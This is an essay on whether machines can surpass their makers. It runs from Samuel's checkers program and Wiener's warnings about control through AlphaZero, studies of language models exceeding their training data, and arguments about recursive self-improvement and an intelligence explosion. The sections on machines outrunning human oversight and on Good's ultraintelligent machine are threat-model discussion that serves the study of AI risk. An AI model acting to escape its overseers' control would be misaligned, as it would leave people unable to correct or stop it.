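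Beating Samuel was not very difficult. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team that solved checkers. In 1962 Samuel's program won a widely reported game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the country's foremost players. Schaeffer found that Nealey's tournament record did not support this, and that he had lost through an elementary mistake. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. A year later, in his second paper on the subject, Samuel wrote that it was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

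The program was therefore weak by expert standards, but Ashby had asked only whether a machine could outplay its designer. If the limit claim means that no machine can exceed its designer's judgement, this one case refutes it, even though Samuel was a mediocre player.

### The dispute in Science

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used the program to argue that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He was answering the common claim that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put in. People who made this claim also assumed that a machine must always remain under human control, and made fun of Butler's predictions on that basis.

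Wiener's main argument about danger concerns speed. He was willing to accept that people can, in principle, understand everything a machine does, but they need time. If the machine acts faster than they can follow, they may not understand what it did, or know that they should use a working off switch, until the damage is complete. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but the patient falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

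Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Nothing happens especially fast, but the bottles accumulate before the owner learns of the problem. His argument therefore applies to any machine, even a slow one, whose effects build up before its owner finds out about them.

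A faster example came on 1 August 2012, when a fault in the trading software of the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The staff took about forty-five minutes to stop it, by which time the firm had lost more than 440 million dollars. The software was not clever and could not learn. An automatic limit on losses might have stopped it sooner. Such limits are the usual answer to Wiener's problem, and they work if someone foresees what to limit.

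Wiener added that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He thought a clever Greek slave in Rome must often have dominated a less intelligent master. This argument is weaker than the one about speed, because the Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, while Samuel's program played well without having any.

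Samuel replied in the same journal on 16 September 1960. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, except for rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in." He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer sets. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think human will is an illusion.

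This seems to contradict Samuel's report that the program had learned to play better than he could. Both can be true only if he had "put in" the final weights without knowing what they would be, just as the rules of checkers determine its solution.

Samuel and Wiener were mostly arguing about different things. Samuel denied that a machine could have purposes of its own, and he evidently thought this enough to show that Wiener's fears were groundless. He did not deny that a machine could exceed its designer in judgement, at least at checkers. Wiener was talking about judgement and control, and his argument about speed did not require the machine to have an independent will.

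The subsidiary intentions are the weak point in Samuel's reply. In Wiener's factory, making another million bottles follows from the instruction to make as many as possible. Wiener also worried about machines that would learn to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring did not match what the country really wanted, such a machine might achieve a winning score and destroy the country. Before using any machine that we cannot interrupt, he wrote, we should be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". On Samuel's account, the purpose would be human in all these cases, but Wiener was worried about human purposes that had been badly specified.

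Samuel never changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. He also thought that Wiener had underestimated in 1952 what computers would be able to do. In another draft, Samuel complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

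Wiener might not have minded the last remark. When *U.S. News & World Report* asked him in "Machines Smarter Than Men?" whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men blamed people for what might go wrong, but they disagreed about whether a machine's makers could be relied on to stay in charge of it.

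### A game between creator and creature

Wiener returned to Samuel's program in a short book about religion and cybernetics, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). In the Book of Job and in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God and the Devil compete for human souls. But God made the Devil and seems to have given him all his powers, so it is hard to see how the Devil could have a chance of winning. Wiener asks whether any creator, even a limited one, can play "a significant game with his own creature".

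Wiener seems to call a game significant when its result is in doubt. Noughts and crosses is not significant for anyone who knows how to play it, because they can always draw. An omniscient being would find checkers and chess just as dull. Wiener concludes that if the contest with the Devil is real, God must be less than absolutely omnipotent.

Human inventors are not omniscient, and Samuel's experience shows that a machine can outplay its inventor. Wiener writes that after a day or so of learning, the program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. With more instruction and practice, Samuel was able to win again. Wiener accepts that in one sense the designer had built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence. But if Samuel had foreseen all of its new habits, he would have beaten it easily.

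The creator in this story recovered because he could also learn. Professional Go players, too, have improved by studying programs that beat them, but they haven't caught up. A person can also end the contest by solving the game, as Schaeffer's team did with checkers.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Wiener expected Go to go on challenging inventors after machines had mastered chess, and it did for nearly two decades after Deep Blue. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had begun by learning from the games of strong human players, so a defender of the limit claim could still say that much of its skill came from people. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by a DeepMind team led by David Silver, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games.

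AlphaGo Zero has a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable weights. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. The program uses these guesses to look ahead along 1,600 lines of play before each move. The search generally finds better moves than the network's first guess. When the game is over, the program adjusts the weights to reduce

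(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π is the share of the search that went to each move. (The full formula also discourages very large weights.) The first term brings the network's estimate closer to the result, and the second brings its first guess closer to what the search preferred. A better network then makes the next search better. Samuel had used much the same idea when he made the score of a position agree with a later look-ahead. He had to write the list of features himself, however, and he knew of no good way for a program to invent its own. AlphaGo Zero's network learned them.

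AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A second, larger network trained for forty days on 29 million games and won 89 out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It was better at predicting what professionals would play, but within a day of training the self-taught program was beating it.

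AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then came to play some of its own instead. Like Samuel's program, it had odd gaps in its skill. It learned about ladders, a simple kind of chase across the board, only late in its training, though human beginners learn about them in their first few lessons.

In December 2017 the team applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. After about four hours of chess training, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs in the world. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics complained that Stockfish had played without its opening book and with an unsuitable time limit. A longer match, published a year later, addressed some of these complaints, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

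The four hours are a little misleading, because AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its practice games. But during a game it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so its advantage did not come from examining more positions.

AlphaGo Zero also allows a direct test of Ashby's question, because the researchers could switch off its look-ahead search and have the network simply play the move it rated highest. In this form it was only slightly weaker than the original AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, so it could probably have beaten almost everyone who designed it. Brute calculation during the game cannot explain that strength. The network acquired its judgement from millions of earlier games, each involving a great deal of calculation, but people also acquire judgement through practice.

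The designers still supplied a good deal. They programmed the rules, which the search needs to try out moves, and set winning as the goal. They also chose the network's form and how it learned. During training, the programs added some random noise to their choices so that they would try moves they might otherwise not have tried. No one supplied an opening, a maxim or an opinion about what a good position looks like. No one lost control either, because neither program could do anything except play board games when someone started it.

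The method also works only where people have an objective test of success, as Wiener said in 1964. His example of a game without such a test was the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the hoops walk about and the Queen keeps changing the rules.

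## How a model trained on human work can exceed the people who produced it

AlphaZero could learn chess without human games because the rules determine who has won. Language models learn from what people have written, and no rule determines whether most of it is right. This is the basis for the data version of the limit claim, that a model trained to imitate people should at best equal them.

The way language models learn gives some reason to doubt that they can exceed the people whose writing they are trained on. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next. Training adjusts the model to make the word the writer actually used more likely, whether or not what the writer said is true. If one writer in ten thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that imitates them perfectly will say so one time in ten, and a model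 that always said Canberra would score worse in training.

A 2025 Mind Matters article on AI and its teachers reaches a similar conclusion, but mostly from the nature of creativity. Isaac Newton owned about 2,000 books and developed ideas that were in none of them. A language model can process a collection comparable to the Library of Congress, but according to the article it only recombines known ideas. The article relies on Selmer Bringsjord's "Lovelace Test", which counts a program as creative only if its output goes beyond what its programmers intended or can explain. The article also states that no AI had solved a major open problem in mathematics by itself, but results from 2026 have put this in doubt.

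Newton is an awkward example for the claim that a model cannot exceed the people whose work it learned from, because he, like other pupils who surpass their teachers, learned from the people he surpassed. The argument from imitation is better because it is based on a specific obstacle for machines, that training a model to imitate people gives it the wrong target.

### Chess players below a rating cap

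Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that the argument from imitation is correct in a simple case. Suppose that k experts answer questions, and that each is equally likely to have answered any particular one. A perfect imitator's answers are a mixture of theirs, so its average score R is the average of their scores:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k.

An average is never greater than the largest number in it, so the model may do better than some of the experts but cannot beat the best one. The researchers call beating the best expert "transcendence".

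They then trained models that did so at chess. They used games from the website Lichess, leaving out those by players rated above a cap. Each model learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. It never saw a board, and nobody told it the rules or the players' ratings. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. It lost a game if it could not produce a legal move in five tries.

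Models that learned from players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. On this kind of scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so the model with the 1000 cap should easily beat anyone it had learned from. The model with a 1500 cap did not surpass its players.

The two successes depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among its predictions. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, and the model imitates its sources as closely as it can. Lower temperatures shift the choice toward more probable moves, and near zero the model almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

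Suppose that players in some position choose the best of four moves 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time. A model that simply imitates them does the same. At a temperature of 0.5, the rule squares each probability, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.04 for each of the others. The best move's share is then 0.16 out of 0.28, or about 57 per cent. At a temperature of 0.25, the share rises to about 84 per cent. A model that always takes the most common move plays the best one every time.

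Now suppose the position contains a trap. Sixty per cent of players make the same tempting capture, 30 per cent find the best move, and 5 per cent choose each of the other two moves. In this case, lowering the temperature makes the model worse.

| Temperature | Best move, scattered mistakes | Best move, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 6% |
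| Near 0 (commonest move only) | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature therefore works like a vote among the players. A weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then give away his queen, but other players blunder in different positions, so the vote excludes most blunders. The measurements fit this explanation. For the model with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. The share of its moves that were Stockfish's first choice rose only from 23 to about 30 per cent, so the players' favourite move was usually not the best one, though it was less often a serious mistake.

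Zhang and colleagues think the model with a cap of 1500 failed because its players were too alike. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes. But more of a 1500-rated player's mistakes are ones that everyone at his level makes, so he does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Players' choices did vary less in the data with higher caps, but the comparison covers only three data sets, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occur many times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

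The models did show better judgement than the players whose games they were trained on. They did not search ahead at any temperature, so the improvement came entirely from which moves they chose. But the same players might have played about as well as the models if they had voted on every move. The researchers similarly say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

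### Choosing and combining experts

Most people know very little about cryptography or international law, so voting cannot explain why a chatbot is competent in both. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes three ways for a model to outdo its sources: removing their errors, choosing the right expert for each question, and combining skills that no single source had. The researchers tested all three in an invented world of people and places, so that the models could not know the facts beforehand. They trained language models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world.

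In the experiment on removing errors, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at the lowest temperature, but close to 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. On a typical question, about twenty experts gave the right answer, while the other eighty gave many different wrong ones.

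Real mistakes are often less scattered, because people who know little about a subject tend to share the popular misconceptions about it. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 10 per cent in the other's. On a test divided equally between the two fields, each scores 50 per cent. If each wrote 80 per cent of the text on their own field, a model that simply imitates the text scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 per cent, even without lowering the temperature. The proof about averages does not apply here, because it assumed that everyone was equally likely to answer every question.

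For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's score on a question, g is his share of the text about it, and E means the average over all questions. In other words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. The researchers tested this by dividing the facts into 5,000 topics. Although each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts, the models became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they kept to their own topics. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they did not know.

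Combining skills was harder. One expert might know where a person was born and another might know who governs that town, so neither could say who governs the person's birthplace. A model learned the separate facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within a single expert's knowledge. It correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20 per cent for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60 per cent. Once it had named the town, it only needed to find the expert who knew about that town.

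This is a modest success, since the model had learned nearly all the separate facts and a person who saw the two relevant facts together would have answered at once. But no expert had the answers it gave. Mind Matters therefore dismisses recombination too quickly. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that blood flows poorly in people with Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment using only published findings, and a small trial later supported him.

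Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three ways leave out "skill discovery". Someone who combines facts about fish oil and blood must already have those facts. To acquire a skill nobody had written down, a model would have to learn from something other than human examples.

### Rewarding right answers

When a program can check a model's answers, training does not have to aim at imitating people. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one or runs tests on the model's code. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and others less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, and the model gets the reward even if it reaches the answer by a method no person has used.

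One common method gives each attempt an "advantage",

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation come from all the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A single success among eight gets +2.65, so training reinforces it more strongly. But if all eight attempts fail, they all get zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the reward on exactly those problems that are beyond it.

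AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because even a game of random moves has a winner. Random strings of letters almost never solve an equation, so developers start with a "base model" that has already learned from human text. That training makes the first successes possible, but it also limits what the model is likely to try.

### Whether rewards teach anything new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether models trained by reinforcement learning could solve problems that their base models could not. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. In one experiment, they trained a base model with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 2,000 mathematics problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent with one attempt, but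 fell slightly, from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent, with 256 attempts.

Training with rewards made the model more reliable without extending its range. On the thirty problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 when given enough attempts. The version trained with rewards solved 19, all of them among those 23. The pattern was similar for programming, though in one sample of coding problems the rewarded model solved one that its base model had missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that rewards mainly sharpen abilities the base model already has. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions solved a wider range of problems than its base model.

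It is less clear what it means for a model to "have" an ability that appears once in many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues themselves note that with enough attempts even random typing would produce a correct solution. A student who wrote down a hundred different answers and could not tell which one was right would not get credit for knowing it. A rise in first-attempt success from 10 to 42 per cent makes the model much more useful, even if it could already find every solution with enough attempts.

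Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k credits lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the rewarded model beat its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

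This reply explains only part of the earlier finding. Wen and colleagues used a language model to judge the reasoning, although they ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six hard AIME problems that it had answered and they could assess. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

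Other researchers have looked for conditions under which training with rewards extends a model's range. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains of up to 42 per cent in pass@128 on tasks slightly harder than those the model had already been trained on, but no gains on tasks that were already familiar or much too hard. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. After training with rewards, their models could solve problems with more numbers than any in their training and build expressions with structures that had not appeared there.

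A model's ability to combine skills seems to depend on practice in combining them. After practising two mathematical skills separately, the models in *OMEGA* (2025) often solved more than 69 per cent of the problems that tested each skill, but almost none that needed both. Their accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that called for a new kind of strategy. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three, a model with four billion parameters got 69 per cent right, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary training with rewards. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practising the skills separately may not teach a model to combine them.

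*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about missing skills, because the researchers controlled which methods their model knew. They gave a small model arithmetic problems in which unfamiliar symbols replaced the numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which is most natural to do by working forwards. In others it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easier to do by working backwards. Models that had seen only one method stalled at about 50 or 60 per cent, however long the researchers rewarded them. Models that had seen both reached at least 95 per cent, mostly by learning when to use each. The researchers saw no new method appear.

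If a model has to get a missing method from elsewhere, a small amount of teaching may be enough. Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of each model's ability and showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of them. They then trained it with rewards, and ran this cycle three times. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary training with rewards lowered it by half a point. Training with rewards can therefore take a model beyond its base, but here the model also needed a teacher.

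These studies mostly agree that rewards select, improve and link things a model can already do at least occasionally. Most of them used fairly small models and mathematical tasks. The leading companies train much larger models for longer, and those models might still develop new methods. The dispute is also about whether a model can exceed its base model, not whether it can exceed people. A base model trained on the work of millions of writers may occasionally solve a problem that few of them could. If training with rewards makes it do so reliably, it can surpass nearly all of them even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right.

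### When the data limit binds

The claim that a model is limited by its training data is strongest where people share an error. In 1500 nearly every European author who wrote about the heavens put the earth at the centre. A model trained on their books would have reproduced the error, and lowering the temperature would have made that answer even more likely. Relying on experts would not have helped, because the astronomers were wrong too.

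A reliable check can correct a shared error if the model sometimes gets the answer right. In the chess position with the trap, 30 per cent of players still found the best move. If a program tries both moves many times and wins more often with the less popular one, rewarding wins will gradually make it choose that move more often.

No such check exists for many questions. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a prison sentence is fair or a history of the French Revolution is well judged. Developers can use people's ratings of the answers as rewards, but then the model learns what the raters approve of, including any mistakes they share. A check may also cover only part of what matters. Wen and colleagues found that a substantial share of the correct answers from their own training run still rested on flawed reasoning, because the reward depended only on the final answer.

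A model cannot learn from a check, even a perfect one, if none of its attempts pass. Suppose a problem needs a method the model would try once in a million attempts. If it meets the problem a thousand times and makes eight attempts each time, its chance of succeeding even once is less than 1 per cent. Someone can show it the method, as Cai and colleagues did, or give it a series of easier problems that lead up to the hard one. A program that learns Go by playing itself gets the easier problems automatically, because its opponent is always about as good as it is. A hard mathematics problem does not adjust to the model's ability, so someone has to find the easier ones.

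## Whether machines that design better machines could leave people behind

Finding those easier problems is part of AI research, as are writing training programs and designing new models. If machines did this work better than people, they could build better machines, which could build better ones in turn. This process, called recursive self-improvement, challenges the limit claim more seriously than one clever program does, because people would not make the later machines. How far it could go depends on whether the improvements shrink from one generation to the next.

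### A machine that builds its equal

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether a machine can build another at least as complicated as itself. He noticed that opposite answers both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another needs a full description of that machine and instructions for assembling it. This suggests that every machine must be simpler than its maker. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations complicated species have descended from very simple ones.

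Von Neumann used "complication" to mean, roughly, how difficult the things an object can do are, regardless of how many parts it has. He proposed a threshold of complication below which machines can build only simpler machines, and above which they can build machines at least as complicated as themselves. He said that above the threshold the process could become "explosive".

To show that a machine could at least build its equal, von Neumann imagined one floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part, such as switches, girders, muscles and tools for joining and cutting. Unit A of the machine builds whatever a coded description specifies, unit B copies descriptions, and unit C operates the other two in the right order. Given a description of an object X, C has B turn it into two copies, then has A build X, using up one copy. C then attaches the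 remaining copy to X and releases the pair.

Now suppose the description is of A, B and C themselves. The machine builds a second set of the three units and attaches a copy of the description, so the new machine can do the same. Von Neumann could avoid circularity by specifying A and B completely before deciding what they would build. The description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, because B copies it. Cells treat their DNA in much the same way, both copying it and using it as instructions, as biologists worked out in the years after the lectures.

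The description can also specify a fourth unit, D, that does some other job. If an accident changes the part of the description that specifies D, the machine's offspring will have a different D and pass it on, so machines like this could evolve. An accident to the part that specifies A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile.

Von Neumann showed in principle how a machine could build its equal. In an unfinished manuscript of 1952 and 1953, he began a rigorous proof for an endless grid of identical square cells, each with 29 possible states. The threshold of complication was a conjecture. He guessed that it would be in the millions of parts, but admitted he had no way to measure complication. He also left open whether machines could progress to more efficient types, because he couldn't define "efficient" precisely enough.

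His machine also does not design anything. It can build whatever someone describes to it, but a better machine needs a better description. Either a designer has to write that description, or random changes have to produce it and some test has to eliminate the many bad descriptions.

### Good's last invention

Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). The timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits the first statement of the modern argument, in 1959, to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war.

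In a 1962 version, Good starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the cost, and "the baby Newton" for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one.

The best-known version is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs:

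1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Many people leave out this condition when they quote him, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that someone would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. Good's paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

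The third step follows from the definition, but that definition compares the machine with one person at a time. Thousands of people work together to design a modern processor, using factories and suppliers that took decades to develop. A machine might be better than any one of them but worse than all of them combined. Its owner could run thousands of copies, but this would help only as far as the copies could divide up the work.

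The fourth step is weaker. Even if each machine can design a better one, Good does not say how much better. The machines could improve for ever by smaller and smaller amounts and never pass a fixed level.

### The size of each gain

The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning that disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop it. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

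His argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that the best human designer scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and builds a machine that scores 120. If every later gain is half the one before, the total gain is

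20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 / (1 − ½) = 40,

so no machine in the series ever passes 140. More generally, if each gain is r times the one before, the total stays below 20 / (1 − r) when r is less than 1. When r is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

| Each gain as a multiple of the last (r) | Total gain after 5 generations | After 10 | After 50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
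| 0.9 | 82 | 130 | 199 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.1 | 122 | 319 | 23,278 | none |

The last three rows are still fairly close together after five generations, so someone who had watched only those generations, with a rough measure of intelligence, could not tell whether the series would level off, climb steadily or explode. Gains can also shrink so gradually that the total has no ceiling. If each generation's gain is 20 divided by the generation's number (20, 10, 6⅔, 5 and so on), the total eventually passes any level, but it is only 90 after fifty generations.

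In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent increase leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, for a total of about 21 per cent. He considers diminishing returns the most serious of the structural objections, but thinks it more likely that a 10 per cent increase would bring breakthroughs and an even larger increase next time.

Chalmers also accepts that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one, so the scale has to fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He could frame the argument in terms of programming ability instead, provided that better programmers can write still better programmers and that programming ability correlates with other abilities people care about.

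A ceiling would not necessarily help people, because every machine is better than every person even in the first row of the table. If 20 points are enough to do a job better and more cheaply than anyone else, people lose that job in the first generation. The limit claim also fails in the first generation, and the size of later gains affects only how far ahead the machines get.

Chalmers treats speed separately. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers says that physical limits would stop this process, but he sees little reason to think those limits are near the speed of a human brain.

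### Chollet on culture and bottlenecks

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued that a mind's intelligence depends on its body, surroundings and culture. A human brain put into an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence. On this view, improving the brain alone would not raise intelligence much. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but only linearly.

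In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human intelligence is much less specialised than Chollet implied, since people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the moon, where none of their ancestors lived. Children always grew up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could manage without them, but Yudkowsky argued that this tells us little about what an engineer could build. He also saw no reason why an intelligence explosion should involve a single mind, since a hundred machines working together could have the same effect.

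The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly" annoyed that Chollet also cited the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem doesn't support Chollet's argument, since it limits people as much as machines.

Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without drawing on centuries of human knowledge of the game and surpassed that knowledge in three days. He asks why other kinds of thinking should be different, since civilisation also taught itself without outside help. One answer is that civilisation took thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because a computer can finish a game of Go very quickly and the rules determine the winner. But a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and an AI researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether a new design works.

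Chollet makes a similar point in *François Chollet*, an interview clip from AI Podcast. He agrees that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving. But he argues that no system exists in isolation, and that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This is a better argument than the one about octopuses because it applies even to a machine that needs no culture.

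### Thorstad on growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, focuses on rates of growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect them to become thousands of times more intelligent soon afterwards. Fast growth often stops. For example, a famous 1960 model used past growth in world population to predict an infinite number of people by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

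One of Thorstad's arguments is that researchers usually find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling required eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Thorstad adds that this growing difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so machines that took over the research would face it too.

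The chip example can also support the other side. Doubling every two years for forty-three years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, while the research needed to maintain that pace rose only eighteenfold. If the chips had done the research themselves, and their research ability had grown even a thousandth as much as their transistor count, they would have kept up easily.

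Thorstad doubts that ability rises nearly that fast. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and modelling oil reserves, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

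Calling the improvement in chess and Go "linear" understates it, because ratings in these games are logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead scores about ten times as much as the opponent, and one with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. Nobody knows whether a linear or a logarithmic scale better suits the ability to do research.

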